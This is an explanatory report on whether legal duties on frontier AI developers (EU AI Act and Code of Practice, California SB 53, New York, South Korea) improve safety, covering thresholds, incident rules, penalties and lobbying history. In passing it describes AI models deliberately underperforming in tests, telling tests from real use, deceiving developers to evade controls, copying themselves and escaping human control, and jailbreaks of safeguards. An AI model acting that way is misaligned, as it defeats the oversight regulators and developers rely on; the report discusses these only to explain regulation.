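# Whether binding rules for general-purpose AI models improve safety

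## What the rules are meant to prevent and how success could be measured

Since 2025 the European Union and several American states have placed legal duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European duties come from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose rules for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Both laws rely heavily on the companies themselves to look for ways their models could contribute to a disaster, write down how they will deal with those risks, and disclose part of what they find. It is hard to test whether these duties make disasters less likely, because of both the nature of the feared events and the laws themselves.

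### The models and their training compute

Under *Article 3* of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model is also distinct from the product built around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. The duties discussed here fall on the company that trains and releases the model, known as the "provider" in the AI Act and the "developer" in the American laws.

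Older AI models did one job each. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) gives the example of a model that found brain tumours in scans from one medical centre but did much worse on similar scans from another. Lawmakers could regulate such a tool by its use, and the Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, set stricter rules for riskier uses. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. A general-purpose model does not clearly fit a scheme based on use, so the final Act contains separate rules for these models.

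Those rules need some way to identify the most capable models, and the laws use training compute. A model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. In training, a computer adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage that uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, followed by a stage of refinement. The chips do arithmetic on floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations (FLOP), so a small cluster of chips running for a year can reach the same figure as a large one running for a month.

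Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. It is not meant to measure danger. Recital 111, one of the AI Act's explanatory paragraphs, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and provides for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve. The count includes compute used to refine the model and generate artificial training data, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute has become a less accurate guide to capability because developers now obtain large gains by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, and the count excludes this later computation.

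### The feared events

The AI Act targets systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the European market and can spread at scale through products built on those models. SB 53 targets the narrower category of catastrophic risk, which covers foreseeable mass casualties or very large property damage. Recital 110 of the Act mentions weapons, offensive hacking, loss of human control, models that copy themselves and harmful bias. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet the Act's duties, has a shorter list. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks and should also look for others.

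The first concern is that a model might give someone with basic training the guidance to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which until now only experts had. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule this out. It is still hard to judge how far the need for materials and laboratory work holds such people back. The evidence on cyberattacks is more concrete. In one competition, an AI agent (a model equipped with tools and able to act on its own) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders can also use AI to find vulnerabilities, and nobody knows whether they or attackers gain more.

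Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so it does not cover the agent incidents of 2026. The remaining risk on the Code's list is harmful manipulation. In experiments, AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text, but documented real-world use of AI for manipulation was not yet widespread.

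Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that "systemic risk" in the Act stands in for uncertainty about what these models will do. In finance, where the term has a longer history, it refers to cascading failures that have already been observed, such as the 2008 crisis. For AI the category is open-ended, and Carey argues that the Act therefore leaves companies to decide much of what it includes. No one can tell whether a rule has reduced a risk that hasn't been defined, so only the four named risks in the category are specific enough to measure.

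### Safety frameworks before the laws

Some developers described these risks in published safety frameworks before any law required them to. A safety framework states which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines a "High" level of biological and chemical capability as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, where a model could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

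METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, dates the first such document to September 2023. The 2024 edition shows that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. At the summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. They promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each was to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies chose their own thresholds and could withhold commercially sensitive detail, and the text set no penalty for breaking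 the commitments.

Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with a published framework. Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA had joined the original three after Seoul. Ten months after the deadline, six of the sixteen original signatories were not on the list (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai). All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, but by METR's count only nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the developer to tests that try to draw out everything the model can do.

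Four large developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before release. By April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### From a legal duty to less harm

The argument for turning such promises into law is that a legal duty will change a company's conduct, the changed conduct will lower the risk, and the lower risk will lead over time to less harm. Any of these steps can fail, so each needs to be measured separately.

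Compliance is the easiest thing to observe. A regulator can check whether a framework is on the company's website and whether incident reports arrive on time. But a company that already did both will pass without changing anything, so compliance alone doesn't show that the rules affected its conduct. The first link, from duty to conduct, has to be measured by changes in practice, such as how many weeks outside testers get with a model before release, or how many releases the company delayed or restricted after a bad test result. These figures are most useful when compared with earlier years and with developers that the law does not cover. Much of this information stays inside the companies.

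*Article 3* of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a risk can fall by half without any visible event. Nobody can measure that probability directly, but a workable substitute for judging whether conduct affects risk is the rate at which independent attackers get past a model's safeguards. Evaluators could give a team the same number of hours with each new model and record how often it extracts instructions that the safeguards should have blocked. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains relatively high. This measure covers misuse better than loss of control. It also depends on the quality of the test, and models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use.

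Harm itself seems the natural measure for the last link. One could count what the Act calls serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This might work for frequent harms such as fraud if reporting is consistent, although a new duty to report will raise the recorded number even if nothing else changes. Counting does not work for catastrophes, as a small calculation with invented figures shows.

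Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe in any year is 2% without the law, and that a working law cuts this to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, if the law does nothing, and 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if it works. A decade without one is likely either way. Someone who started with even odds on whether the law works would be about 53% confident that it does after such a decade, and would need some 290 years without a catastrophe to reach 95%. If a catastrophe happened in the first year instead, the odds would move only to two to one that the law had done nothing.

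The real situation is worse than the calculation because the underlying chance changes over time. Models change within months, so a law could lower the risk from each model while the total risk rises. Carey recalls a remark by Charles Perrow, who studied the dangers of nuclear power, that reactors had not yet run long enough for people to learn how they could fail, and thinks the same may be true of AI. Near misses, such as a theft of model weights that the company stopped midway, are more frequent than disasters and therefore more informative. Using them as a measure assumes that whatever prevents small failures also prevents large ones, which is plausible for some of the four risks but unproven for any of them.

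### What companies would have done anyway

Even a clear change in companies' conduct does not show that the law caused it, because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the law.

SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. An inspector checking Anthropic's website on 2 January 2026, the day after the law took effect, could have recorded that the company met the publication requirement. But Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy before the Seoul summit, at least nineteen months earlier. The law therefore had no effect that day on whether Anthropic published a framework, and it would be wrong to count the company among the law's successes. Carey makes the same point about the AI Act's documentation duties, since many developers already fulfilled many of them.

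The law may still affect Anthropic. Because it requires the company to "comply with" its framework, a departure from the framework could be a violation, which would matter most in a year when competition tempts the company to drop an expensive promise. This effect would be hard to observe, because the company would simply keep a promise it might otherwise have dropped. A developer may also adopt a practice early because it expects a law, and a comparison of the months before and after the law's start would then miss the law's influence. Where a company's framework matches the law, the law may instead have followed the framework. METR sets passages from the frameworks beside the Code and SB 53, both of which ask for the capability thresholds or risk tiers that several companies were already using.

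Developers that had no framework until a rule required one are better test cases, though some of them had signed the Seoul commitments and might have published one later anyway. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, which is a reason not to assume that every developer would have done everything without being required to.

Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026. More than 100 independent experts helped to prepare it, and it makes no policy recommendations. It concluded that it was "too early to assess in detail" how the new requirements in the AI Act, the Code, SB 53 and a South Korean law would affect companies' practices or actual risk. This was hardly avoidable, since the European duties were about four months old and SB 53 was not yet in force when they stopped collecting evidence. But they also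 found little evidence on how well risk management works in practice under any regime, because of a lack of incident reports and standardised external audits that time alone will not fix.

Each kind of evidence available since then covers only part of the chain. The enforcement record is evidence about compliance. Studies of company documents, along with surveys and interviews, are evidence about conduct and sometimes about its causes. Research on safety tests addresses the link between conduct and risk, and the agent incidents of 2026 are the closest we have so far to direct observations of the end of the chain. Strategic models and studies of older hazardous industries provide predictions and analogies for the parts with the least direct observation.

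## What the laws require of developers

The European duties for the most capable models begin at a tenth of California's training-compute threshold. They are also far more detailed, and most of that detail is in the Code.

### The AI Act's two tiers

Some duties apply to every general-purpose AI model on the European market. The Act gives no figure for what counts as one, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a rule of thumb. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That amount of compute is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. There are exceptions both above and below the compute threshold. For instance, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech does not qualify,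 because it does only one job. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy on EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirements if the model carries no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute to do so. Most businesses that customise a model therefore have no obligations as model providers.

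The stricter tier is for models with systemic risk. *Article 51* of the European Commission's consolidated text describes these as models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that the model will reach it. In the same notice, the provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold and end if the Commission accepts the argument.

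When the European Commission designates a model below the threshold, it can consider the model's autonomy and use of tools. This matters for AI agents, which have no separate category in the Act. The Commission applies the ordinary rules for models and systems to them.

For models with systemic risk, *Article 55*, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, adds four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
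- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release and use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

The article sets no numbers for any of the four requirements, so it does not fix how low a risk must be, how much testing is enough or how many days count as undue delay. It has not changed since 2024. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026, Future of Life Institute edition), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, but did not change Articles 51 to 55.

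### The Code's safety and security chapter

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by expert groups that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired, turns these four duties into a procedure. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are open to all providers.

A company that signs the chapter must first have a safety framework. The framework describes the company's risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and the points during training at which the company will run quick extra tests. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must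 then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year, the company reviews whether the framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it, and records any departures and the reasons for them.

For each model, the signatory then lists the systemic risks. The list must include the four risks named in the Code. The signatory must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but it decides which of these risks are systemic. It writes scenarios of how each listed risk could cause harm.

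The developer then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, using tests of the model and other evidence such as past incidents and interviews with experts. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". Testers must draw out at least as much capability as the people likely to misuse the model could, and they must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

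Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company does not need them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has been through the whole process or was already on the market when the Code was published. Nor does it need them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

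That judgement is the step that affects safety most directly. For each of the four named risks, the company must set measurable tiers based on what the model can do, such as OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical capability. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. The company must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin in case tests are flawed or safeguards fail. It may go ahead with the model only if the risk is acceptable by these criteria. If it isn't, the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code sets no maximum level for any of the risks.

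It also does not prescribe particular safeguards against misuse. Companies can filter the training data, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse certain requests, or initially limit access to vetted users. The safeguards they choose must withstand deliberate attacks, including jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the model's restrictions.

The Code's security requirements are more concrete. A signatory must be able to keep the weights from a criminal team roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. It must also protect them from insiders, including AI models themselves. The Code lists measures such as a register of every device that stores the weights and a check on access rights at least every six months, but a company may use others that achieve the same aim. A model is exempt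 from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The company records all of this in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include the results of all relevant evaluations, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, and any available reports by external evaluators. The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the day it releases the model. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The company doesn't need the office's approval, so it can lawfully release a model before anyone there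 has read the report. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a more capable model is about to replace them. The company has to publish only summaries of the framework and the report, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

After release, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the type of harm. A signatory has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of model weights. It has ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law. The deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. Follow-up reports are due at least every four weeks until the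 company resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. Near misses have no separate deadline, but the company may have to revisit its framework and its Model Report after one.

### What a signatory gains

Until a harmonised standard exists, the Code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, gives a legal presumption that a company has met its duties.

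The AI Office also promised that for the first year, until 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and help them implement the rest. Signatories may still receive lower fines, because *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

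A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a provider compare its measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. The Code therefore influences companies that refused to sign it, even though it does not bind them. The Commission could once have given an approved code general validity across the EU, but the Digital Omnibus removed that option.

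The Commission's powers over these providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists them as demanding documents, getting access to a model to test it, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

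### SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those it uses to refine the model later. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

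The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover manipulation of public opinion, which is on the Code's list.

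A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and its response to incidents. The developer has to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the statute does not require it to use any. It must review the framework every year and may change it at any time, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

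Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and state how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. This duty covers the period before release, when AI companies already use their newest models in their own research.

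All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

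Because of these definitions, the same event can be reportable in Europe but not in California. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt. A signatory of the Code must report the theft within five days. SB 53 requires no report because the theft has not caused death or injury, even though the thieves can now strip the safeguards from their copy. The agent incidents of 2026 later tested both sets of definitions.

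The law also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not silence employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, or punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Since the authorities see little of what happens inside these companies, employees may be the most likely source of evidence that a developer has ignored its own framework.

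California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misses an incident report, makes a false statement about its risks or does not follow its framework. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.005% of that revenue, compared with the European maximum of 3%. Several violations could add up to more, but the publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry the largest developers more than the penalties. The law includes no general duty to make a model safe. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature says it aims to increase transparency and adds that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

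### What other laws add

New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and also requires a published framework. The main differences are that developers must report incidents faster, within 72 hours, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and can issue rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

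Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. These audits would fill a gap in SB 53, which does not require anyone outside a company to check whether the company follows its framework. Two Californian bills, as introduced in 2025, deal with the auditors. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would limit conflicts of interest. SB 813 would let private bodies designated by the state certify AI developers, and would give certified developers a defence in civil lawsuits over harm from their models. Whether that defence improves safety depends on how strict the certifiers are. Developers would choose and pay them, so a certifier known for leniency could attract more customers.

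South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. The government set its compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP by decree. Developers of AI systems above this threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A developer that neglects these duties risks this fine only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem.

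| | AI Act with the Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue line | None | $500 million for most duties | $500 million | None for the safety duties |
| Main duties | Evaluate, mitigate and secure; file a framework and Model Report with the AI Office | Publish and follow a framework; publish transparency reports; send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Publish and follow a framework under a state supervisor | Assess and reduce risks; monitor incidents; submit results to the ministry |
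| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None fixed in the act |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won |
| Start date | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |

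### Two worked examples

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, two to compute the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is 6 × (2.5×10¹¹) × (2×10¹³), or 3×10²⁵ FLOP. The company can check this against its hardware. If each chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 chips will need about 87 days.

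The planned training run would use three times the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which it will pass after about 29 days. The two weeks for notification start before training begins, because the company already knows from its plan that the run will pass the threshold. If it approves the run on 18 January 2027, it must notify the Commission by 1 February. If it has signed the Code, it must by 1 March approve a framework that covers the model. For a release on 1 June, evaluators who need 20 business days should have the model by early May. The Model Report is due on the day of release, and an update normally follows by 1 December. These requirements do not depend on the company's revenue.

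The same model was trained with 30% of the compute that would make its developer a frontier developer under California's SB 53, so that law places no duties on the company unless it has trained another model above the threshold. The model is also below the thresholds in New York and South Korea. If the company kept the model off the European market, none of these laws would require the company to test it for dangerous capabilities or report an incident.

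Under SB 53, a company that trains a model with 2×10²⁶ FLOP, twice the compute threshold, is a frontier developer. If it has $300 million in annual revenue and no affiliates, it is not a large frontier developer. It must publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It does not have to publish a framework, summarise its risk assessments, or report risks from internal use to the state. The $1 million penalty applies only to large developers, so the attorney general cannot use it against this company even for a missed incident report. New York's framework duty does not apply to it either.

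In Europe the company has the full set of duties because its model used 20 times the threshold amount of compute. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of revenue, whichever is higher. For this company it is €15 million, since 3 per cent of its revenue would be only $9 million. The model would also meet South Korea's compute test if the company offered it there.

The second example shows a weakness in the revenue threshold. How much a model can help someone build a weapon does not depend on its developer's revenue the previous year. The case for sparing small companies paperwork is therefore weaker here than in most kinds of regulation, where a small company usually does less damage. A newcomer with generous investors could train one of the world's most capable models before it has much revenue, and its safety staff may be less experienced than an established developer's. The heavier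 duties would apply to it only in the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

### The company writes the standard

The AI laws mostly rely on management-based regulation, in which the state requires a company to study its own risks, write a plan for dealing with them and follow it. Lawmakers could instead prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter on every model's output. They could also prescribe a result, such as a maximum success rate for attacks on a model's safeguards, and leave the method to the company.

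This choice is reasonable because developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, and a technical requirement written in 2024 might have been useless or even harmful by 2026. A fixed limit on results would also need a reliable way to measure the risk, which does not yet exist for most of the four named risks. A duty to plan can also cover dangers that lawmakers did not anticipate.

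Compliance with SB 53 is a poor measure of how much risk remains. For example, one large developer might promise in its framework not to release any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have failed to break its safeguards, while another promises to consider appropriate safeguards in light of all the circumstances. If both release such a model without outside tests, the first has violated the law and could face a penalty, but the second has probably complied, although its model is just as dangerous. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises. They can also amend their frameworks before doing something an old promise would forbid. Both practices are restrained because the framework and the reasons for any change are public, so employees, journalists and customers can object.

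The Code leaves less room for this. The second company's framework would fall short because it has no measurable tiers, and the AI Office could challenge it. Signatories also have to keep their frameworks at the "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. If one developer finds a better way to test for a dangerous capability, the AI Office can ask the others why they have not adopted it. In principle, the standard rises as the best companies improve. The Code's fixed numbers, however, concern procedure and security, such as the days allowed for a report or the strength of encryption. The company still proposes how much risk the public should bear, and the AI Office has to show that the proposal is inadequate if it wants a different one.

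That makes the quality of outside scrutiny important. An auditor can check whether a company carried out the tests it promised in its framework, but needs an outside standard to judge whether the framework is adequate, and neither law supplies one. The AI Office has more authority than a private auditor because it can demand documents and test a model itself, but it needs staff who understand the models well enough to dispute the developer's reasoning.

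## How safety advocates shaped the rules

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have had auditors check developers and a state board set standards for the audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, had the same author and the same compute threshold, but neither the auditors nor the board. Europe's rules also changed a great deal between the first proposal and the final text.

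Comparing drafts of the rules is a good way to see what safety advocates, meaning groups that campaign for laws against the most severe risks of AI, gained and lost. It is weaker evidence of who caused each change, because officials, companies and advocates often wanted some of the same things, and a startling event could change all their positions at once.

### General-purpose models enter the AI Act

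The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. If a company built a hiring tool on another firm's model, the duties would have fallen mainly on the company selling the tool. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from new technology, was among the first groups to press lawmakers to cover the model as well. It argued that a flaw in one model can reach every product built on it, and that usually only the model's provider can inspect the training data or retrain the model.

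The EU's member states acted on general-purpose AI before Parliament did. In December 2022 the Council, where they negotiate EU laws, agreed on a text that applied some of the high-risk requirements to it. The Council's negotiators had started on those provisions before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot's success cannot explain why they took up the subject. OpenAI had already lobbied against such treatment, arguing in a paper it sent to EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine published the paper the next year.

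ChatGPT drew more attention to the subject. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein and colleagues. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, published a brief against leaving general-purpose models out of the Act, backed by more than 50 experts. Two months later Parliament adopted a text with duties for providers of "foundation models", a common name for large models that others adapt. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament cited by Gstrein and colleagues, explained that Parliament wanted to cover the whole chain from model to product. Providers would have to look for risks early, test for safety and cybersecurity, and document more, whatever their customers later built.

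In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted Parliament's position with a joint paper proposing that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through mandatory codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young companies that their governments hoped would compete with American developers, had lobbied against binding rules. Gstrein and colleagues also name Spain among the states that challenged Parliament's position. The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December after a 36-hour final session, and Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

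Safety advocates won binding duties for model providers, backed by fines, although three of the largest member states had wanted codes of conduct instead. Those three governments secured much lighter rules for most providers, and a code became the usual way to comply. Parliament's text would have required every provider of a foundation model to assess and reduce risks, but the final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk.

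One of the Future of Life Institute's smaller requests shows how hard it is to assign credit. In a 2023 position paper, the institute recommended that lawmakers treat foundation models and generative AI as kinds of general-purpose AI, in both the definitions and the rules. The final Act has only the general-purpose category, which matches the request. But Gstrein and colleagues write that legislators may have chosen the broad definition because it was flexible.

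### The Code's drafts

The Act left most of the detail to the Code, so the debate shifted to the Code. The independent experts who chaired the drafting published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues counted 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

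Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the largest AI companies privileged access. The third draft's list of consultations partly supports the complaint, since it includes workshops for providers but none specifically for civil-society groups. Workshops for providers are defensible because providers have to carry out the measures and know things about their models that nobody else does. But the workshops also let companies answer objections on the spot, which a group responding to a survey cannot do. The drafts alone don't show what the workshops changed.

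The final Code kept some demanding provisions from earlier drafts. It requires companies to judge each model against risk criteria set in advance, as the third draft did, and to begin assessing risks while a model is still in development. Early assessment matters because a company can do harm with a model, or have it stolen, before releasing it.

Oliver and colleagues dropped performance indicators from the third draft of the Code, told participants not to expect them in the final version, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. An indicator attaches a measurable quantity to a commitment. A hypothetical example is the share of a company's dangerous-capability tests that an outside team has repeated. Without common indicators, it is harder to compare companies or to follow one company over several years, and both comparisons are needed to find out whether the Code changes anything.

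The list of risks that every signatory must assess also shrank, from six in the first draft to four in the final Code. The final list leaves out large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. This was a bigger loss for civil-rights groups than for groups concerned with catastrophes, whose main worries (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) stayed on the list. Automated AI research, which also worried the latter groups, returned to the debate in California in 2026.

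### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both of California's bills. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm and make reasonable efforts to prevent such harm. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

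A developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the compute used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $200 million of compute, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

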